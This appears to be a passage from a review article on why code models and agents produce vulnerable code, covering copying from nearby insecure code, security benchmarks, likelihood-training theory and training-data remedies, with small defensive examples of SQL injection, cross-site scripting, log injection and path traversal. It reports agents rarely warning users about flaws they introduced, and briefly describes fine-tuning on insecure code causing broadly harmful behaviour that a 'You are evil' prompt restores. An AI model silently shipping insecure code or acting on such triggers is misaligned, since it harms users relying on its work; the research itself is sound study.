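This larger gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, because there was no version of these projects without similar code to compare against. The researchers also counted a program as working if it compiled, which is a much weaker check than the tests in the web experiment.

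Some of the models may have seen the original projects in training. In 64% of runs, the readable reasoning of GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, included references to recalling the original code. Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs, but had no network access. Even so, the code the models were given made a large difference.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether nearby insecure code makes agents' work worse in general. They had agents work beside applications whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new task, such as unsafe database queries beside a program with no database. The changes in quality were small and inconsistent, even when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. The vulnerabilities that agents did introduce mostly belonged to the same classes as the ones nearby.

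This is good evidence that the agents were copying, but not that ordinary bugs would have the same effect, since all the neighbouring applications worked correctly. The Codex experiment did use ordinary bugs, but its pass rates don't distinguish copying from a general decline in performance.

Tools that suggest a programmer's next edit can also copy flaws from code the programmer recently changed. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) examines these tools. In one test, the edit history contains an SQL query built by joining strings, while the current file uses placeholders, which are safer. A tool that suggests joining strings has followed the history instead of the current file. According to Sun and colleagues, the study found that insecure patterns can spread to new code this way.

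It is less clear whether agents would repair the existing flaws, because the published example of a task from the open-source projects required the agent to leave all other code unchanged. Agents could still have warned the user, but rarely did. Among vulnerable solutions, the final message mentioned the vulnerability in 11.8% of cases for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.9% for Claude Opus 5 and none for the other three models.

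### Warnings and requests for review

Instructions changed how much the agents copied. In the open-source projects, the agents wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure, and telling them to follow the existing structure and style widened this gap to 39–55 percentage points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed it for every model, as did a general reminder to follow security best practices, but gaps of 11–32 points remained. With the security reminder, Sol wrote secure code every time when the similar existing code was secure and 68% of the time when it was insecure.

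The results for the web applications were less consistent. The warning to be careful removed the harm from insecure neighbours for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for Sol. Secure neighbours also helped agents less when they were given this warning than when they were told to follow the existing style. Sun and colleagues infer that caution makes agents rely less on all existing code, rather than helping them tell good patterns from bad ones.

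The researchers took vulnerable solutions from the open-source projects and, in the same conversation, asked the agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. They counted an answer only if it identified the specific vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra identified it in 75.8% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%.

In a separate branch of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 75% to 79% of the explanations, the agent cited other code in the project that had a similar vulnerability. A model's explanation of its own choices may be a rationalisation, but the experiment independently supports this explanation, because changing only the other code changed what the agents wrote.

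The agents reviewed only vulnerable solutions, so the results do not show how often they would wrongly flag secure code. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the agents could fix the vulnerabilities they found. They suggest adding a review step before an agent finishes its work, but did not test one.

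## Vulnerable code written without a flaw in the prompt

Code models also write vulnerable code when the prompt contains no flaw to copy. The clearest cases are tasks that can be done securely or insecurely, where the user does not mention security. For example, a model asked for a function that looks up an item by owner and name could write either the insecure `find_joined` or the secure `find_placeholders`.

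Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, mostly because researchers choose very different tasks.

### GitHub Copilot in 2021

The first large study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), tested an early preview of GitHub Copilot. The researchers started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They left out seven that their method could not test and wrote three unfinished programs, or scenarios, for each of the other 18. They adapted some from CodeQL's documentation and MITRE's examples and invented the rest.

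They designed each scenario so that a naive answer could work and still contain the weakness. In one, Copilot has to write a function for a website that says hello to the user. Its third-ranked suggestion put the username straight into the page:

```python
return "Hello {}!".format(username)
```

Someone could supply a "name" that contains a script, and the browser of anyone who opens the page would run it, an attack called cross-site scripting. Copilot's fourth suggestion was secure because it used `escape(username)`, which turns the script into harmless text.

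The researchers requested 25 suggestions per scenario and discarded any that did not compile. They checked the rest with CodeQL, or by hand where CodeQL was unsuitable. They looked only for the weakness the scenario was about, and counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained that weakness. They did not check whether the programs worked.

Of the 1,084 programs, 44% were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. Two smaller experiments, one with variations of a single database prompt and one with the hardware language Verilog, brought the total to 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

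In 50 of the 54 scenarios, Copilot wrote both vulnerable and non-vulnerable programs from the same prompt. In three, it wrote only vulnerable ones. So it could usually produce code without the flaw. However, the researchers also counted unfinished or wrong code as non-vulnerable, so the non-vulnerable programs probably include some of it.

In the database experiment, 6 of 25 programs from the basic prompt were open to SQL injection. The number was 13 when the researchers misspelled words in the prompt and 10 when they added "in a secure manner" to the comment. With only 25 programs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

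### Did the prompts already contain flaws?

Pearce and colleagues write that none of their scenarios contains the weakness from the start. However, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024), which reused the 54 scenarios to test ChatGPT, found that two already contained vulnerabilities and excluded them. One of the database prompts also deliberately included a vulnerable function, and 17 of the 18 resulting programs were vulnerable. When that function was secure, none of the 18 programs were vulnerable. Like the results in the previous section, these concern copying.

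Even if the two flawed scenarios were the ones that produced the most vulnerable programs, removing them and the deliberately flawed database prompt would lower the share of vulnerable programs only from 41% to 38%.

Other prompts contain no complete flaw, but their existing code makes one easy to introduce. In one, the C code sometimes frees a block of memory early, and Copilot has to write the final clean-up without using or freeing that memory again. Nine of the 12 programs were vulnerable. Some prompts also request safe code. One requests C code that safely lists the contents of a folder the user names, and all 21 programs let an attacker run arbitrary commands. The 40% figure therefore combines several situations, and only some of them are neutral requests with clean code.

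Some of the flagged programs may also be harmless. In one scenario, Copilot's top-ranked suggestion converts three random numbers to text and reserves 32 characters for each. Pearce and colleagues count it as vulnerable because a number of this type can take up to 47 characters to print. But these numbers come from the function `rand()`, which on the Linux system they used never returns more than 2,147,483,647, a value that takes only 17 characters to print here. The code is careless, but an attacker could not exploit it as written. The researchers deliberately did not assess whether the weaknesses they found were exploitable.

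### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, has given new models the same kind of test since 2025. Each task is a single function with part of its body replaced by a comment describing the missing code, which the model has to write. Veracode leaves out any other context, partly because existing database queries might influence how the model writes a new one. These tasks therefore fit the clearest cases better than many of the Copilot scenarios do.

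The tasks cover four types of flaw in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. The flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection. The last of these can occur in a line as simple as this:

```python
log.info("Failed login: " + username)
```

If Wiley enters his name followed by a line break and `Failed login: mara`, the log gets a second entry that falsely records a failed login by Mara. Removing line breaks from the name prevents this.

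Veracode grades the results with its static analyser. It does not test whether the code works, but it checked a small sample by hand and found that models very rarely avoided a flaw by failing to do the task.

The average share of secure code in Veracode's tests hardly changed for a year. *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported flaws in 45% of tasks across more than 100 models. In the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), 55% of the code was still secure, while the share that compiled had risen from about 50% to 95% since 2023. The *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, gives an average of 56% for 11 new models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%.

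In October, Veracode (2026) announced its first meaningful gain, with the average score rising to 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Veracode calls 73% a record, up from 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The best score has barely changed since then, because one percentage point is less than one task out of 80.

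Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that the October average covers 18 models instead of 11, so part of the rise may come from the choice of models. Scores within one family are better evidence of progress. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in the summer of 2026, according to Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Opus 5.5 scored 73%, a gain of 24 points over Opus 4.1 in a year. Other developers still have models near 50%, and the lowest October scores were between 44% and 50%.

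In the July report, models wrote secure code in only 30% of Java tasks, compared with 57% for JavaScript, 58% for C# and 63% for Python. Veracode suspects that models have learned too much from Java code that predates modern security practices, but it has not tested this explanation.

Size made little difference. Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and those with fewer than 20 billion averaged 51%. Models specialised for coding did no better than general ones. Reasoning models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest. Veracode suggests that reasoning acts as an internal code review. That is plausible, but reasoning models also tend to be newer, and the comparison does not control for that.

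Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. As Vonk notes, its October post concludes that a mid-range model combined with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without one. Veracode uses the same scanner to judge which code is secure. It chose four types of flaw that it believes the scanner detects accurately, but it doesn't publish an independent check of the grades. The lack of a check is a bigger problem for the absolute figures than for comparisons between models, since all the models are graded with the same scanner.

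### New features in real projects

Filling in one function is much easier than most work people now give to agents. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on larger tasks. They searched open-source Python projects for vulnerabilities that developers had fixed and written tests for. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix and removed the vulnerable feature. An agent then wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security.

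The resulting benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from 100 projects and covers 79 types of weakness. The reference solutions change an average of 175 lines. The researchers checked the security tests by hand and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution.

One study tested four models in three agent programs. Claude 4 Sonnet, released in 2025, produced the most working code when run in one of them, SWE-agent. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but its solutions were both working and secure on only 11.8% of tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of solutions that were both working and secure, 12.9%, although only 37.1% of its solutions worked.

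Many of these flaws are subtler than joining strings in a database query. In one task, Claude has to write the function that the web framework Django uses to check a password against the stored version. Claude's solution returns immediately if the account has no usable password. Django's secure version does extra work in that case so that the response takes about as long as usual. Without this delay, an attacker can measure response times to find out which usernames exist. A user who asked for a password check probably wouldn't think of this, and many experienced programmers might not either.

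Zhao and colleagues included a light, general reminder about security in the agents' prompts, so SusVibes is not a pure test of requests that leave security out. If the reminder had any effect, it should have made the code more secure. They also tried telling Claude exactly which type of weakness each task could lead to. This raised the share of its solutions that were both secure and working only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer of its solutions worked overall.

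If Claude had simply not been thinking about security, naming the weakness should have helped much more, so in many of these tasks it may not have known how to prevent the weakness in that particular code. In another test, Claude had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list before it started. It chose an average of 7.2 types per task, though usually only one was correct, and still missed 44% of the correct types in the tasks where its code worked but was insecure.

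More recent agents are much better at making features work. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard based on an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. Its best combination in June 2026 was the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5. Hyrax (2026) reports that 84.9% of that combination's solutions worked and 24.0% were secure. An older entry for Claude Sonnet 4 in Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* lists 55.3% working and 7.8% secure. The share of working solutions that were secure therefore rose from about 14% to 28%, but most still failed the security tests.

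Even these scores may be too high, because the fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. Compagna (2026), in *Recall not reasoning*, found that some scores were inflated because agents sometimes recalled a project's actual fix or found traces of it in the files they were given. The gap between working and secure code remained after Endor Labs corrected for this. Results also vary between runs, so Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* recommends treating each score as uncertain by 2 to 3 percentage points.

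The results were very different on the short tasks in *CWEval*, where roughly 70% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working code was secure. *CWEval* and SusVibes both consist of tasks that tend to lead to vulnerabilities, so their figures don't describe everyday code.

### Comparisons with human programmers

Neither Pearce and colleagues nor Veracode asked people to do the same tasks, so their results don't show whether models write more vulnerabilities than programmers do.

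SusVibes allows a limited comparison between agents and human developers. Every task comes from a feature whose human-written version failed the security tests, so the original developers would score zero. An agent that scores 11.8% beats them only because Zhao and colleagues selected tasks on which people had failed. Other programmers would surely have got some of them right. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires recreating the situations in which developers introduced the vulnerabilities, which earlier benchmarks did not do. They built 105 C and C++ tasks for this purpose.

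*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022), an earlier study with a similar approach, gave Copilot the code that came before known human mistakes. For improper input validation, Copilot was more likely to repeat the mistake than to write the later fix. It was more likely to avoid null pointer errors, where a program uses memory without checking that it received any.

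Pearce and colleagues found the opposite for null pointers, with 58 of 66 programs vulnerable. The prompts may explain the difference. In an example from the 2022 study, the prompt ends with the word `if`, which strongly suggests a check. The scenarios of Pearce and colleagues included no such cue.

At least some of the time, people write code with these tools rather than handing the work over to them. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) found no significant difference in the types of flaw between code that people wrote with Copilot and code they wrote without it. Copilot was then an early autocomplete tool whose suggestions people could reject, so the result is weak evidence about agents that write whole features.

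### Flaws that models avoid and flaws that remain

Veracode's results vary far more by type of flaw than by model. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which models wrote secure code, with the October figures as Vonk reports them.

| Type of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
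| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |

A model that always avoided the first two flaws and never avoided the others would score 50%, about what many models score. The overall average of around 55% therefore depends heavily on Veracode's choice of flaws.

Veracode attributes the pattern to the information each defense requires. Placeholders are safer than joined strings wherever the values come from, so a model can learn to use them as a fixed rule. Preventing cross-site scripting or log injection depends on whether a piece of text comes from a user, and that information may be in another file. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation that more training data will not solve.

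Its own scores suggest otherwise. The averages in the table are too low to match the headline figures, probably because they include older models. In July, the four types averaged 49%, while the 11 new models averaged 56%. SQL injection and cryptography make up 40 of the 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 68%, or about 54 tasks, so even if it got all 40 SQL injection and cryptography tasks right, it must have written secure code in at least 14 of the other 40, or 35%. For the October leaders, the minimum is about 45%, assuming Veracode used the same mix of tasks.

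The best models therefore avoid cross-site scripting and log injection much more often than the table suggests. They may have learned to clean up any text before displaying or logging it, which wouldn't require tracing where the data comes from. Vonk reports that Chris Wysopal of Veracode expressed a similar caution about the recent gains on cross-site scripting.

Results for the same flaw also depend on the task. Only 19% of Copilot's programs in the 2021 scenarios were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, a far smaller share than in Veracode's tests of much newer models. One reason is that Pearce and colleagues did not count a program as vulnerable when it passed a name to a separate page template that might make the name safe. One of their three scenarios also supplied a function for cleaning up the text.

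What we can infer about a model's knowledge from a failure depends on the type of flaw. If a model sees only one function and cannot tell whether a variable contains a user's text, it may omit a safeguard because it lacks information. A reviewer who saw only that function would have the same problem. Missing information is much less likely to explain SQL injection, because the secure version is better whatever the values are.

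If Veracode is right about the training data, frequency alone does not determine how models write SQL queries. Veracode argues in its spring update that the data contains many more queries built by joining strings than queries with placeholders, and that models write the more common form. But models avoid SQL injection in more than four out of five of Veracode's tasks.

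## Why likelihood training reproduces errors

Likelihood training rewards a model for predicting the code that people wrote, whether or not that code works. A model that did this perfectly would make the same mistakes as people, as often and in the same places. It would also predict what a reviewer would write about those mistakes. This follows from the training loss, but applies to real models only if several assumptions hold.

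### What the training minimises

Let x be a piece of code from the training data and y a token that might come next. Write p(y | x) for how often y follows x in the data, and q(y | x) for the probability the model gives to y. When the actual next token is y, the loss is −log q(y | x), which is small if the model gave y a high probability. The average loss after x is

loss = −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

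where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) gives

loss = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The first term is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. Training can't change it. The second term is the divergence of the model from the data. It is zero if the model's probabilities match the data's exactly and positive otherwise, because log t is never greater than t − 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the data's probabilities, including those of mistakes.

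Suppose 30% of the programmers who start a loop like the one in `total` stop it one item early. A model gets the lowest average loss, 0.61 (using natural logarithms), by giving that mistake a probability of 30%. A model that gave it only 10% would write better code, but its loss would be 0.76, so training would raise the probability towards 30%.

The same holds for whole programs, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the program. If many people produced equal shares of the data, the best prediction is the average of their individual probabilities, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transcendence*. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a low loss requires predicting faulty reasoning just as much as valid reasoning.

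### An illustration with careful and careless programmers

The formula also explains why a bug in the prompt can lead to more bugs. In an invented example, half of all programmers are careful and make errors in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and make errors in 40%. Each file has one author, and the model sees the earlier functions but not who wrote them.

If the file so far contains one function with a bug, the probability that its author is careless is

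0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

and the probability of a bug in the next function is 0.89 × 0.40 + 0.11 × 0.05, or 36%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Earlier functions in the file | Probability that the author is careless | Best prediction of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22.5% |
| One with a bug | 89% | 36% |
| One without | 39% | 19% |
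| Three with bugs | 99.8% | 40% |
| Three without | 20% | 12% |

A weaker model that ignored the earlier functions would always predict a 22.5% chance that the second function has a bug. Its average loss on that prediction would be 0.533, compared with 0.519 for a model that uses the first function. Training therefore favours the model that uses it, and the gap in the predicted chance of a bug between buggy and clean prompts grows from zero to 18 percentage points. With three earlier functions, as in the Codex prompts, the gap is 28 points.

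This matches the direction of the Codex size trend, but the illustration changes only how well the model predicts. A larger model is usually also better at programming, which may be why the larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than the smaller ones after buggy examples.

The model's own output also becomes part of its context. If it writes a bug in a clean file, the best prediction then gives a higher probability of a bug in the next function, so its mistakes would tend to cluster.

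### When the prompt is clean

If a flaw is common enough, a model can also reproduce it without an earlier mistake. Suppose 60% of the training code that matches a prompt builds an SQL query by joining strings, and 40% uses placeholders. A model that has learned these proportions will write the insecure string-joining version 60% of the time if the software samples directly from its predictions. If the software always picks the likeliest option, the share rises to 100%. At a temperature of 0.2, which Chen and colleagues used in the Codex experiment, the share would be about 88%, assuming the two versions differ at a single token.

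Something similar happens in ordinary text. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that always choosing the most likely token makes models use common tokens too often and rare ones not often enough. One model chose about 40% fewer distinct tokens than the human text contained.

But picking the most likely option removes mistakes that only a minority make. If 40% of the matching code were insecure, none of the output would be insecure. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. They trained one chess model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both models played at about 1500, better than anyone in their training data. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less varied data.

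The vote helps only when people make different mistakes, a condition that *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states as uncorrelated errors. Typos probably meet it, but a habit that thousands of programmers learned from the same old tutorial does not. We should therefore expect low-temperature sampling to remove many careless slips but preserve, or even amplify, popular insecure patterns.

A model may reproduce a mistake even when most of its training code is correct. If 36% of programmers make an identical mistake and the rest split evenly between four correct versions, each correct version has a probability of 16%. If all five versions begin with different tokens, the most likely first token is the one that begins the mistake.

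Likelihood training can even make a model correct an error it should keep. In one contest task that McKenzie and colleagues describe, models had to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", and larger models were more likely to write "priors" instead. Whether a model reproduces an error depends on how likely that error is in context, not just on whether the prompt contains it.

### Why the same model can detect the flaw

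The most likely text after a piece of code depends on where the code appears. Another database function, perhaps with the same flaw, might follow `find_joined` in a company's source file, while an explanation of SQL injection might follow it in a security tutorial. A model needs to predict both kinds of text to achieve a low loss.

A request for a database lookup is more like the source file, while a request for a review is more like the tutorial. Because p(next code | earlier code) and p(reviewer's comment | code and a request for review) are separate distributions, the model can match both, and likelihood training doesn't require it to apply what reviewers write to the code it is about to produce.

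On this account, models also detect flaws by imitation. A model would be best at finding flaws that people often discuss, and it would learn reviewers' mistakes along with their knowledge. It might also flag too much, because people write advisories about flawed code but seldom write to say that code is sound. That would fit the result for Llama3.3-70B, which flagged every sound program that Dai and colleagues checked, although that model had also had further training.

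Another possible reason for the gap is that writing something correct is harder than recognising it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. These are mainly that there are many more possible errors than valid answers and that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur.

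This result holds even if the training data contains no errors, so a model that has never imitated a mistake could still be better at recognising mistakes than at avoiding them. But the classifier uses the model's probabilities instead of its answer when asked to review code. The errors in the proof are also chosen uniformly at random, and many of those would be much easier to spot than a realistic bug.

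### What the argument assumes

For likelihood training to explain the flaws that a real model writes, the following should be true:

- The training data contains the flaws.
- Flaws cluster by author, file or project, so that one makes another more likely.
- The model infers the quality of the code from the prompt.
- The software picks tokens roughly in line with the model's predictions.
- Later training does not overrule what the model learned.

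The clustering and the inference matter only when the prompt already contains a flaw. When the prompt is clean, a model can still produce a flaw just because it is common in similar code.

### Flaws in the training data

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on 4.4 million Python functions from public code. The static analyser Semgrep flagged 4.98% of these functions for problems such as security flaws, poor practice or useless code. It flagged 5.85% of the roughly 552,000 functions that the fine-tuned model then wrote.

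Next, they removed the flagged functions and those that were not valid Python from the data, and fine-tuned the original model again. Semgrep flagged only 2.16% of the new model's functions. On HumanEval, pass@1 was 50%, compared with 51% before the cleaning, so the new model wrote working code about as often.

However, most of the issues were not vulnerabilities. Going by the published shares, security issues fell from about 5,000 to 2,800, or 45%, while total issues fell by 69%. Issues that Semgrep classes as affecting correctness fell by about 32%. The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the data and to grade the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about flaws that Semgrep misses.

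Only about 1% of the training functions had a security issue, but most functions do nothing that could be vulnerable to attack. How often models write vulnerable code depends on the share of insecure code among functions that do the same job as the one the user wants, and this share could be far higher.

Other studies support this. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on code that had passed a vulnerability check made their code more secure without making it less useful. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one model on a set of Python functions and another on the 94% of them in which an analyser found no vulnerability. When asked for a function to check whether a user exists, the model trained on the full set inserted the name directly into the query, while the other used placeholders. But the second model's query repeated the condition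 `username = ?` several times and needed correcting. The test had only five prompts, and most of the code from both models was too poor to judge.

In *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. They concluded that few studies vary one property of the data while keeping everything else the same.

### Mistakes that the data does not explain

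Some errors come from a lack of skill. In the experiment by Improta and colleagues, 0.84% of the training functions contained invalid Python, compared with 7.13% of the functions the model wrote. Removing the invalid functions from the training data lowered the model's rate only to 6.68%. A model that copied the proportions in its data would have made far fewer of these errors.

The model also wrote some flawed patterns that were rare in the data, such as an `if` statement that does the same thing whether or not its condition is true. So the model may not have learned a mistake from people, even if an analyser can identify it.

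Kalai and colleagues explain why such errors are unavoidable for many models. A model may have too little information, for example about a fact that appears only once in the data, or it may be unable to represent the relevant pattern. In their example of the second problem, a model that predicts each word from the previous two has no basis for choosing between "his mind" and "her mind" after "He lost it and was completely out of".

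An unfamiliar prompt can also cause mistakes. The training data may contain little code that works around a wrong line, which could explain many of the failures that Dinh and colleagues observed, even if the model does not infer that the author is careless.

These explanations make different predictions. If a model lacks the skill, changing the earlier code should not help much. If unfamiliar input confuses it, strange but correct code should also cause more errors. If likelihood training is the cause, the most harmful earlier code should be code that looks like the work of someone who makes that kind of mistake.

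### Inferring quality from context

Programming languages and libraries change, so researchers can test whether models follow the age of the surrounding code. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) measured how often models completed code with a deprecated function, one that a library's developers advise against using. The rate was 70–90% when the existing code came from outdated functions, but only 9–18% when it came from up-to-date ones. However, the deprecated function may sometimes have fitted the older code better.

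Chess is a better test of whether a model infers skill, because every player has a rating. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model to predict the next character in game records that did not include ratings. Karvonen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

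The model's estimate of skill also affected how it played. Against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, it won 69.6% of ordinary games but only 16.7% of games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen computed a "skill vector", the difference between the model's activations in games by strong and weak players. Adding this vector raised the win rate to 43.2% in games that began with random moves, but only to 72.3% in ordinary games.

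Karvonen plausibly suggests that the model continued the random games as if weak players were playing them. This is close to what the careless-programmer illustration predicts. It isn't the whole explanation, since the model still won far fewer of these games than ordinary ones. Unfamiliar or already losing positions may account for the rest.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as input and predicts the move that player would make. They selected more than a million positions in which the model makes a serious mistake at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

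The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal activations into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the layer only on activations from the highest rating kept most of the improvement at lower ratings, which suggests that the gain did not come mainly from teaching the model something new. At least in these positions, the model played badly even though much of the information it needed was available in its activations.

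Code has no equivalent of a chess rating, and its flaws may not come mainly from programmers who are careless in general. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested mostly repeated the classes of vulnerability they saw nearby, which suggests that models infer something narrower than carelessness, such as whether a project checks array bounds. The arithmetic in the illustration still works if we replace "careless" with "does not check bounds", but it then predicts that models will copy that specific flaw rather than write worse code overall.

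### Is the data or the objective at fault?

One response is to keep the bad code in the training data but label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.5 million Python files. A checker scored each line for violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before the line according to its score. After training, they prompted the models with the "good" marker to generate code.

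They compared this with ordinary likelihood training on the same files and with filtering, which removes the files with the worst scores. Labels and filtering both reduced style violations, and filtering reduced them most. Filtering was also the only alternative they tried that matched ordinary training on HumanEval with 100 attempts per problem. Labels did better on another task, avoiding offensive text, where they cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

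The success of labels shows that neither bad data nor likelihood training is enough on its own to make a model produce bad output, since the labelled models learned from the bad lines and still minimised the same kind of loss. Labels help because ordinary training teaches p(code | prompt), while the user wants p(code | prompt, and the code is good). Without labels, the model must infer what quality of code to produce from clues in the prompt.

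Labels are only as accurate as the checker that assigns them. In the careless-programmer illustration, the chance of another bug after one bug is 36%. If a perfect checker had labelled every function, asking for "good" code would lower this chance to zero. If the checker had missed half the bugs but never flagged sound code, the same request would lower it only to 22%. Style violations are easy to detect automatically, but many bugs and vulnerabilities are not.

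Newer work on labelling training data mostly has aims other than reducing copied errors. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a recent open model, describes labelling training texts with their type, language, domain and source, and does not list correctness among its examples. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that, with detailed quality scores, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that otherwise took 100 billion. That result measures learning speed rather than how many errors the model copies. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), the benefits of such labels vary between tasks.

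A user can try to supply the missing label in the prompt. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that adding a file name suggesting a solution and a comment introducing "the correct implementation" raised an open code model's HumanEval score from 33.6% to 40.8%, but had a negligible effect on the related model StarCoderBase. The developers tried the comment because models sometimes left the function empty, so it may have helped mainly by preventing empty functions.

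Researchers can also change the training objective. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), Wang, Finlayson and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included toxic Reddit posts. In one version, they left the toxic passages in the text but removed the loss on them. The model still used these passages to predict what came next, but it was not trained to predict the passages themselves.

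Probes on this model distinguished toxic from harmless comments better than probes on a model trained normally on the same posts, and this model also wrote less toxic text. So a model can learn to recognise something without being trained to produce it. This has yet to be shown for bugs, which are often much harder to separate from the surrounding code than an insult is from a conversation.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a request for a flaw to the fine-tuning prompts, such as an instruction to write code that works only on the given test. The aim is to keep the model from showing the flaw when a user doesn't request it. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied a similar instruction to insecure code, because fine-tuning on such code can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations.

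With the label, the model still learned the harmful behaviour but rarely showed it by default. Telling the model "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and even a prompt about writing secure code did so to some extent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-4.1.

### Training that comes later

The formula describes a base model, but most people now use models with further training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. They also note that later training reduces some errors that models copy from their data, such as common misconceptions. The proportions in a current model's output can therefore differ greatly from those in its original training data.

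This may be why models usually avoid SQL injection in Veracode's tasks, even if most queries in their training data are built by joining strings. Alternatively, the training code that best matches those tasks may be safer than average.

Training models with rewards for passing tests should reduce bugs more than vulnerabilities, because a working but vulnerable program gets the same reward as a secure one unless the developer also tests for security. Veracode's results fit this pattern, since models' code became much more likely to compile after 2023, while its average security hardly changed until recently.

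Experiments by Sun and colleagues show that later training hasn't removed the influence of existing code. But that influence may not come from likelihood training. Users often want new code to match the code around it, so instruction tuning and preference training may reward a model for following existing patterns. Researchers could separate these causes by giving a base model and its later versions the same prompts, with either secure or insecure surrounding code, and measuring how the difference between the outputs in the two cases changes after each stage of training.

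## What counts as detecting an error

Researchers use the word "detection" for several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. For example, the function below should let users read files from one folder on a server and nowhere else:

```python
import os

BASE = "/srv/files"

def read_file(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
    if not path.startswith(BASE):
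        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

`realpath` works out which file a name really refers to, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` fails the check. But suppose the server also has a folder called `/srv/files-private`. Its path begins with the same characters, so a request for `../files-private/keys.txt` passes, and the attacker gets the keys. The name for this type of flaw is path traversal, or CWE-22. The repair is to require a slash after the folder's name:

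```python
    if not path.startswith(BASE + "/"):
```

A crude reviewer might use only one rule: any function that opens a file named by a user is vulnerable to path traversal.

| Task | The crude reviewer's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether `read_file` is vulnerable | Vulnerable | Yes |
| Judge the repaired version | Vulnerable | No |
| Name the type of flaw | Path traversal | Yes |
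| Point to the faulty line | The line with `open` | No |
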